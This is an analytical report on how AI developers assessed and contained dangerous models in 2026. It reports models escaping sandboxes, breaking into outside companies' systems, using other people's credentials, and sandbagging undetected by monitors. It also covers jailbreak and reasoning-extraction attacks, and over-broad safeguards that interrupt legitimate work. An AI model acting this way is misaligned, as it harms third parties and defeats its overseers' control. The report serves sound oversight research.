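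Developers often act when they "cannot rule out" a capability, partly because missing a dangerous model can do more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards. Suppose the first error does fifty units of harm and the second does one. Safeguards are then worth adding once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 2%. These numbers are invented and the real ones are unknown, but a developer that waited until danger was more likely than not would be treating the two errors as about equally bad.

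Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its new precautionary safeguards might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. When a company treats a model as dangerous because it cannot rule the danger out, outsiders also don't learn from its announcement whether the model is dangerous, and the company has less reason to run the expensive trial that would show them. Precaution still seems the right policy for models close to a threshold, since a good trial may take longer than the interval between one model and the next.

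### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber level

OpenAI's models went from its High cybersecurity level to its Critical one in about seven months. In February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution. Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed at High. On 6 August, after a few days of internal tests on Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. After more tests, OpenAI said on 1 September that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold.

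The automated tests gave OpenAI reason to investigate further but were not enough to establish whether Astra had crossed the threshold. One test, ExploitBench, supplies 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and measures how far a model gets in turning each into an attack. Astra scored 100% even at its lowest effort setting. But the flaws were all public, and OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead exploited a different one it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws during the test.

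The expert-led tests most closely matched the wording of the threshold, which concerns unknown flaws in well-defended systems. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and some standard tools, and let it run up to 64 subordinate agents at once. They could step in for safety or to check results, but not to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. The specialists then noticed that this build lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into higher privileges.

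Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never succeeded against a fully hardened target. It also failed all seven challenges that Irregular classes as "Elite". Seven failures are weak evidence of inability, though, because a model with a 35% chance of solving each such challenge would still fail all seven about one time in twenty.

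On a strict reading, the published evidence falls slightly short of OpenAI's definition. The definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems, but the expert-led tests covered only one browser and one operating system, both widely used. It also requires that no human intervene. The specialists gave Astra no technical help, but they told it that its first success was against the wrong build, which a real attacker working alone would have had to discover. OpenAI was still right to apply the Critical level, because Astra had already done most of what the threshold describes and further tests would have delayed safeguards for a model that staff were using inside the company.

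### Novices, experts and biological weapons

Astra's biology results were less clear. OpenAI uses four tests of laboratory knowledge to judge whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated an upper bound by counting every refusal as a success.

| What the test covers | OpenAI's indicative threshold | Astra's raw score | Astra's score with refusals counted as successes |
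|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Obscure, hands-on knowledge about making a biological threat | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

One of the four results depended on how refusals were counted. On the 60-question test of hands-on knowledge, Astra answered 38 questions correctly and refused 16. It scored 63% if refusals count as wrong and 90% if they count as correct, and the threshold was 80%. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its own scores. That method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which supports OpenAI's conclusion that Astra passed the threshold.

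Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution and noted that laboratory trials might change this. OpenAI also ran four tests for the Critical level, which concerns experts and novel threats. In one, Astra had to predict how well altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble. A score of 1 would mean a perfect ranking, and OpenAI's threshold was 0.6. Astra scored 0.528, almost exactly the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. It missed the other three thresholds by wider margins. But OpenAI based those three thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and regards them as preliminary, so the finding that Astra is below Critical depends on how accurate the experts' estimates are.

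In September 2026, Anthropic similarly judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had crossed CB-1, its threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. That autumn, in a reply to a critic reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's strict biological filters by citing "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people. His comment fits the CB-1 finding. The CB-2 finding is harder to support because that threshold covers the whole path from design to deployment, and a company can test only parts of it.

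Few human trials are public. A randomised trial published in February 2026 gave novices a series of laboratory tasks like those needed to recreate a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025 and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many people completed the whole series, but hardly anyone in either group did, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

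This result is surprising given that models beat most experts on the exams. Novices may fail because they lack practical skill that they cannot get from written answers, or because they don't know what to ask. The trial supports scepticism about the exams, but it provides little evidence about Opus 5.5 or Astra, which are more than a year newer than the models its participants used.

### Is AI already doubling the pace of AI research?

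In 2026, the hardest decision was whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for AI research. The threshold would be met if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says the company reported in August that AI made its research significantly faster but, in its view, not yet twice as fast. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog ai.rud.is, found noticeably less conviction in that rating than before, because the company's best task-based tests had stopped distinguishing between models.

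Anthropic again found no sustained doubling in September, when it published the system card for Opus 5.5. It put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement). The company filed for a share offering on 26 October and amended the filing on 2 November, according to Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1*. Journalists reported in early November that Anthropic had warned investors it might soon meet the threshold. Companies list many possible risks in such filings, so the warning was not a finding that the threshold had been crossed.

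METR staff assessed Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of their summary. They interviewed about 15 key employees and saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. They also used Anthropic's capability index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

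METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought AI was probably causing most of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, wrote that by her reading Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Cotra's reading is reasonable, but the evidence does not establish it. The central estimate is just below two, and the interval extends well to either side. The choice of baseline could move the estimate in either direction. METR compared recent progress with a period when AI was already giving researchers some help, which would make the speed-up look smaller than it is. But Anthropic's policy uses the fastest pace sustained over several generations of models, and a faster baseline would reduce the multiple. Anthropic also counts a doubling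 that it expects, which favours Cotra's reading, because a company that measures 1.9 and sees the figure rising should probably expect it to reach two.

It is unclear whether Anthropic has changed its finding since then. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute, because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers advance. That is a fair reason, since a guide to faster AI research would speed up the race, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

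OpenAI assesses the same danger by testing its models on tasks. Astra found the cause of 32 of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. This was below OpenAI's indicative threshold, and the company concluded that Astra had not even reached the High level for self-improvement. Results like this are easier to reproduce than an estimate of the pace of progress. But a company's progress can speed up greatly with models that still fail a fifth of its hardest tasks, so OpenAI's method could detect the danger later than an estimate of pace would.

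### When tests stop working

A test is saturated when every new model scores close to the maximum. It can still show that a model has an ability, but it can no longer rule out a more dangerous one. OpenAI retired two tests it had used to assess High cyber capability because they were saturated, and it is considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the table above. Replacing tests is sensible, but the company must then set new thresholds with no record of how earlier models scored, and it becomes harder to track progress from one model to the next.

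Tests can also contain ordinary mistakes. In a protein test that OpenAI has retired, a model had to find which of five candidates would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred that only one would, because a label in the test software included "single_true".

Models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that this may happen more consistently than researchers believe. A model could then underperform on purpose (known as sandbagging), perhaps because a person told it to or to improve its own chances of release. Anthropic is responding by making its tests more realistic, but it admits that its ways of measuring whether a model recognises a test are imperfect.

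Anthropic also looks for sandbagging directly. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that this method depends on the tested model's intentions appearing in its visible reasoning, which might stop happening as models become more capable. Later evidence from OpenAI supports him. In tests, Astra could underperform without the monitors noticing. OpenAI stressed that Astra had been instructed to evade monitoring in those tests, and that it was otherwise less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions.

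Sandbagging mainly casts doubt on findings that a model has not crossed a threshold, such as Astra's rating below High for self-improvement or Anthropic's judgement that Opus 5.5 had not crossed CB-2. A model can easily give a wrong answer about proteins or fail to fix a bug on purpose. The finding that Astra is Critical in cyber is not open to the same doubt, because a model cannot fake a working attack on a browser.

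### Who checks the grading?

Unless a law requires an audit, outsiders see only the parts of a developer's self-assessment that it agrees to show them. Anthropic has let METR see more than most. METR read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and published a review of the report in March 2026 (METR, 2026).

METR's next review, in May, was more critical. METR (2026) examined the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report that argued about the catastrophic risk from models that automate research. METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, and it considered the staff survey weak evidence. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had left out of the public report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.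 Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR expected the public report to reflect them.

Outside review can therefore improve a company's reasoning, at least when the company cooperates, but it does not always happen. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not. Mowshowitz also notes that by late October METR had again questioned Anthropic's method of assessing risk, while agreeing that the risk was low. A company can reach the right answer by a poor method, but the method matters more as models approach a threshold and the answer becomes less obvious.

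OpenAI has responded to the charge of self-grading partly by involving outsiders earlier. It published SecureBio's and Irregular's results alongside its own, including Irregular's failure to find any successful attack on a fully hardened target, which counted against OpenAI's own conclusion. Amodei, replying to his critic, pointed instead to decisions that had cost Anthropic money. He said its biological filters drive away some legitimate researchers, and that it withheld its Mythos-class models from general release from February until June 2026 while it strengthened cyber safeguards. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will accept losing money for the sake of caution once it believes a model is dangerous, but they do not show that its tests would reveal the danger in time.

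## What safeguards follow, and have they contained the models?

Developers safeguard a dangerous model by limiting what customers can get from it, guarding its weights against theft, and restricting what the model itself can do. The restrictions on the models themselves failed most visibly in 2026, when models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were testing got into the systems of real organisations.

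A model's capability level determines when safeguards must be in place. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires them for a High model before deployment. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity therefore affected OpenAI's own research before it affected any customer.

### Misuse by customers

Refusal training rewards a model for declining dangerous requests. The model then tends to refuse them but doesn't always do so, and people keep finding ways of asking, called jailbreaks, that get around the training. Developers therefore add classifiers, separate programs that block requests and answers that look dangerous. They also close suspicious accounts and reserve some abilities for vetted customers.

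Vetting is especially useful in cybersecurity. Someone who asks a model to find the flaws in a program may want to repair them or exploit them, and a classifier often can't tell which from the text.

Axios reported on 1 September that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities of OpenAI's Astra. The version that OpenAI began to release two days later refuses advanced cyber requests, and the company plans to loosen the restrictions for more organisations through a programme called Daybreak. These restrictions greatly reduce the number of people who can use the dangerous abilities directly. But if the public version is the same model behind stricter filters, as seems likely, anyone who gets past the filters will have abilities that OpenAI rates as Critical.

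CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes a similar scheme with three tiers. Security teams and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for the defensive tier. Only organisations can apply for the next tier, which allows authorised attacks on a client's systems. The tier with the fewest restrictions is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight control, and Anthropic and the US government jointly vet its members. Partners in an earlier version of the scheme found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026. Refusing all such work would also have prevented those discoveries.

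The strength of these safeguards varies a lot between companies. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, tried 1,500 combinations of publicly known jailbreak techniques on each of four leading models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding the first one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, while FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 on the other two models without success. Since attackers can choose which model to use, the strongest safeguards protect the public only from misuse that less protected models can't assist.

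Anthropic has tested its own safeguards much harder. In one bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for the flaws they report, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks attacking the company's biological classifiers. They found a severe jailbreak for one of eight test questions and weaker ones for three others. Anthropic also built Anvil, an automated attacker based on Claude. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reported in October that Anvil beat the human results in 23 of 24 evaluations within 48 hours. It matched them in the other, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report.

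Anvil also broke through the cyber safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model that Anthropic tried, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours. In another test, it looked for ways to make a model reveal its private reasoning. It found the first substantial leak after 435 requests, whereas human experts had needed about 102,200.

Anthropic ran and reported this comparison itself, and Anvil may have had inside knowledge that the bounty testers lacked. Even so, the results limit what we can conclude from FAR.AI's test. Claude Fable 5 withstood a large set of known attacks, but an automated attacker that invents new ones is a much harder test. Anthropic can use Anvil to find and fix flaws before a release. An outsider with a sufficiently capable model could build a similar tool and might be hard to spot, because 435 requests could pass for an ordinary customer's work, while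 102,200 probably could not.

A classifier also protects only the conversations it runs on. Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026, a gap that covered 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic presumably knows more about its contractors than about its customers, so the danger was probably smaller than it would have been with the same number of customer chats. But nobody needed a jailbreak to avoid the classifiers, so testing how well they resist jailbreaks would not have revealed the gap.

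In cybersecurity, blocking only the most advanced requests would leave much of the danger in place. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, all involving Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more capable Mythos family. It concludes that AI poses a larger risk by helping attackers work faster and with fewer resources at every stage of an operation than by writing attack code, the ability that worries commentators most. Many of those stages involve ordinary programming that no classifier could block without also stopping legitimate customers.

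### Theft of the weights

None of these measures applies to someone who has copied the weights. RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels for model weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the attackers that a company's defences should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the defences should stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
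| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

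In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach and expected companies to need government help to achieve it. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework recommended about SL2 for models that help with weapons or cyberattacks, and about SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. The higher level makes sense because a thief could use the stolen model to build better ones.

The levels depend on what attackers can do with a given amount of money and skill, and AI is changing that. Astra's 29-hour attack on a web browser would normally have required scarce specialists. A criminal group with a similar model might be able to do what RAND expected only of a state agency, so a company that reached SL3 in 2024 could be less secure now even if its defences haven't changed.

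Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This fits RAND's advice to keep weights on a small number of tightly controlled systems. The company is also replacing outside suppliers' software with its own, and it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei considers that number typical of AI-assisted searches across the industry. Outsiders cannot translate the number into a RAND level without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain, but it suggests that the company's earlier models were less well protected than anyone knew at the time.

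A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which requires the model's answers but not its weights. The copy may have none of the original's safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that a model's private reasoning is especially valuable for this, because it contains steps that the final answer leaves out. In an internal test, automated attackers recovered such reasoning from GPT-6 Astra in 54.0% of attempts on average. After OpenAI improved the safeguards, the attackers succeeded in 0.2% of attempts against the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

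That is a very large improvement, though only against the attacks OpenAI tried. The measure also leaves ordinary answers open to copying, because customers have to be able to see them. OpenAI points out that a model trained on many harmless answers about programming and defence may learn skills that also work for attack. Restricting access and closing accounts can slow this copying but probably can't stop it while a model has many users.

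### Containment of the model itself

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI explained how it manages risk from training to release. It relies on alignment (training a model to behave as its developer intends and to respond to human oversight), isolation, blocking safeguards and monitoring. The balance among these changes as a model moves from research to internal deployment and then to the public.

Isolation is a major safeguard during research. OpenAI trains its leading models without live internet access, inside "sandboxes", computing environments that limit what a program can reach. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company has teams of its own models try to escape from these environments. If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work.

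Monitoring is the second line of defence. In the system OpenAI described in August, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that use more computing power and examine the model's actions, its reasoning and the whole sequence of events. Staff receive the most serious alerts and should pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI estimated that the system added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

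A pause is useful only if it takes effect quickly. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes OpenAI's Control Room system, which gives each research job an identification number. The software that runs the models checks this number before it produces more output, so cancelling the number stops the job within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the models stop too. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly rewrite the code for their individual jobs, and a safeguard in that code could easily disappear.

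Before staff outside the research environment can use a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees can then give the model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November account, says that at this stage OpenAI relies more on alignment, live monitoring and protections built into its systems, such as blocks on sending sensitive data to unauthorised destinations. For a public release, OpenAI adds further tests, including some by outsiders, and reviews the alerts from internal use.

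This shift is hard to avoid because a model that can't reach anything is of little use. But it means that OpenAI relies more on alignment as it gives models more freedom, and alignment is harder to verify than a network barrier.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that alignment failures are hard to find. Fixed tests cover failures the company already knows about. Observing models doing real work reveals others, but rare failures may take a long time to appear and monitors may miss them. Auditing agents search for failures deliberately, and have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

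OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect models to behave better when they notice a test. Tests can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is. They still help to compare models, because models that scored well also tended to do well in real use. OpenAI warns that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be sufficient for the next.

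Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though it can use it for safety and security work once the model is cleared for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Mathur. Two weeks may be enough to notice an obvious problem, but OpenAI discovered its worst problem with a long-running model only after staff had started to use it.

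### Safety cases in practice

OpenAI now requires a written argument before much of this work can go ahead. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any leading training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grading program rewards it for success. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration for these documents.

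The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises what the documents should cover. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating at its tasks, repeatedly test the barriers with models from the current training run, and keep tamper-proof records of what the models did. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model might then learn to hide bad intentions from them, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

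By November, OpenAI required every research job that runs AI agents to link to an approved safety case. Only six weeks earlier, the company had called full safety cases an aspiration, so the approved documents probably fall short of what an aviation regulator would accept. The requirement is still useful because it makes someone responsible for approving the argument before the work starts, and Control Room can refuse a job that lacks authorisation.

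Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is now examining an argument of this kind at OpenAI. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists its four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not provoke such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
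- the monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The other claims depend heavily on the last one, about detection. If a model can hide its reasoning, observing no attempts is weak evidence that none took place. The detection claim most needs outside scrutiny, because Astra could underperform unnoticed when instructed to.

### The breaches of 2026

The first warning came from an OpenAI model trained to work for long periods without help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff gave the model a public benchmark task and told it to post the results only on Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which asked for a public posting on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI soon closed the posting, but other people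 had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that tracks entire sessions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

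A much more serious breach took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual safeguards against misuse. The models escaped from the isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR later found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to work out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers.

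No customer had access to these models in that form, so safeguards that begin at release could not have protected Hugging Face. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the breach to a new aircraft crashing onto bystanders during a test flight.

Before the breach, OpenAI monitored the work it considered most dangerous, mainly internal use of its leading models and their largest training runs, but not every job in which a model used tools. Afterward, it extended monitoring to all training and testing that involved tool use for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also strengthened the sandboxes, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and redesigned its networks so that one compromised job should not be enough to reach the internet.

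The news led Anthropic to review its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests that used another company's environment, and had then gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The incidents went back to April. Software released by one of the models ran on 15 outside computers. Anthropic halted cyber tests with outside partners for several weeks and urged other developers to search their records too. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, Meta has also disclosed that a model got into real organisations' systems during testing.

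Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked which models and period those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now confirm there were no other incidents. Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September. The three incidents amount to about one in 47,000 runs, and at that rate a company could expect about 21 in a million such runs. With only three events, the true rate could plausibly be three times as high or one-fifth as high.

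On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began examining it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October.

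These may be only a small part of the total. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company's agents escaped from test environments in at least 80 incidents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. These are a plaintiff's claims, and the 80 incidents could include both trivial and serious cases. The count also can't show whether escapes are becoming more common without the number of runs.

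### Repairable mistakes or weakening barriers?

The breaches could be ordinary mistakes that companies can fix, or a sign that isolation works less well as models become more capable.

There is good evidence that many of the mistakes can be fixed. The September escape involved a configuration error, and Anthropic's incidents came from tests set up wrongly. In July, OpenAI was not monitoring the agents that attacked Hugging Face closely enough to stop them. When it later replayed the recorded activity with its new safeguards, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A replay is a favourable test, since OpenAI built the safeguards knowing what had happened. The September incident is stronger evidence because it was new and the monitors caught it even faster.

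But better configuration would not have prevented every breach. The July escape depended on a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI's long-running model escaped from a sandbox that had held earlier models doing the same task, so the escape was at least partly due to the model itself. The September escape came a month after OpenAI announced stronger barriers around its research.

OpenAI concluded from the July breach that isolated environments alone cannot contain highly capable models. It does not claim that its current environments are impossible to breach.

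Both explanations can be true, because a mistake matters only when a model finds and uses it. A rough formula for the expected number of escapes is

escapes ≈ R × a × n × p

where R is the number of runs, a is the share of runs in which the model tries to get out, n is the number of usable flaws in the environment, and p is the chance that a model which tries will find and exploit any given flaw. The formula works when p is small.

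Suppose a company makes a million runs a year, its model tries to escape in one run in a thousand, and the environment has ten flaws. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exploiting any given flaw, the company should expect about ten escapes a year. If it repairs half the flaws but its next model is twice as good at finding them, it should still expect ten. Halving the flaws again would not help if the number of runs also doubled. Training the model to try a tenth as often would reduce the expected escapes to one, which helps to explain why OpenAI relies more on alignment as its models improve.

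These numbers are invented, but they show what outsiders would need to know. A company could keep an old version of its sandbox and instruct each new model to escape from it. Because every model would be trying, the results would measure ability rather than inclination. If newer models escaped much more often, isolation would be weakening. The company could then test one model in both the old and current sandboxes to see how much the repairs had helped. OpenAI already has teams of models trying to escape, so it may have much of this evidence.

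Companies could also publish the cause of each escape along with the number of runs. If they are fixing flaws faster than models find new ones, escapes per run should fall, and previously unknown flaws should not cause a growing share of them. The strongest evidence that isolation is weakening comes from the long-running model, but it doesn't separate the ability to escape from the inclination to keep trying. Earlier models stopped trying, so nobody knows whether they could have escaped if they had continued.

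Even if isolation weakens, monitoring might compensate for some time. In the July attack, the agents took more than 30 hours to get from their first escape to Hugging Face's systems, which would have been ample time to stop them. If the time a model needed for such an attack halved every four months, it would fall from 30 hours to less than half an hour in two years. An alert after 30 minutes would be too late, and only an automatic pause would help. Real attacks may not speed up so regularly, but EconoTimes reports that OpenAI already rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, a level its predecessor had not reached two months earlier.

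The evidence so far suggests that companies can repair individual failures but should not expect repairs alone to contain future models. The July flaw and the long-running model's escape are hard to explain by carelessness alone. However, there have been few well-documented incidents, and companies discovered several of them only because they started looking.

More evidence may come from the four organisations that OpenAI has let in to carry out independent assessments. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors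 but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. According to OpenAI's announced plans, the assessments mostly concern whether models would try to subvert their developers and whether anyone would notice. None seems to focus on how well the sandboxes contain successive models.

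## What holds a developer to its own framework?

Until recently, only a developer's own managers and its reputation held it to its framework. Each company writes its framework, judges whether it has kept to it, and can rewrite it when a promise becomes burdensome. California and the European Union now attach legal duties to these frameworks, and New York will do so from January 2027, but companies still choose most of what they promise.

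### What companies have promised in writing

In December 2025, SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, scored the twelve published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

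A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. No real company comes close, because companies do well on different things. For example, if one company scored 60% on testing and 10% on oversight, and another did the reverse, each would average 35%, but a company that copied each one's practice in its stronger area would average 60%.

The gap between typical and best practice was widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score was 20%, but a company combining the best practices would score 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. These omissions are hard to excuse, because banks and airlines solved such problems long ago and AI companies can copy their solutions without any new science. In risk analysis,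 even combining the best practices would score only 39%. Every company did badly at defining how much risk it would accept, though the field's immaturity is a better excuse here.

The study graded companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, so a reckless company with a detailed policy would outscore a careful one with a vague policy. Some of the scores are out of date because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks.

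### How commitments bend

Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. A company that promises only to consider pausing, where appropriate, can hardly break that promise, even if it continues development after a model crosses a threshold. Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them, so outsiders can't assess the safeguards before the danger arrives.

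Other clauses let a company do less if its competitors are less careful. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

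Stelling and colleagues warn that clauses measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose five companies have safeguards that stop 95% of attacks, and a sixth releases an equally dangerous model whose safeguards stop only 50%. If the five may each lower their safeguards to just above 50%, the least careful company has set the standard for everyone. One argument for such clauses is that strict safeguards achieve less when attackers can use another company's model. But attackers don't all find the weakest model at once, and every company that relaxes its safeguards gives them another choice.

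A company can also rewrite the framework itself. The SaferAI study found revisions that weakened commitments without a clear justification. Unless a company publishes its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from an unjustified weakening of its commitments.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic made the most disputed revision. Version 3.0 of its policy dropped the promise not to train or release more dangerous models until the company had the matching safeguards. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe".

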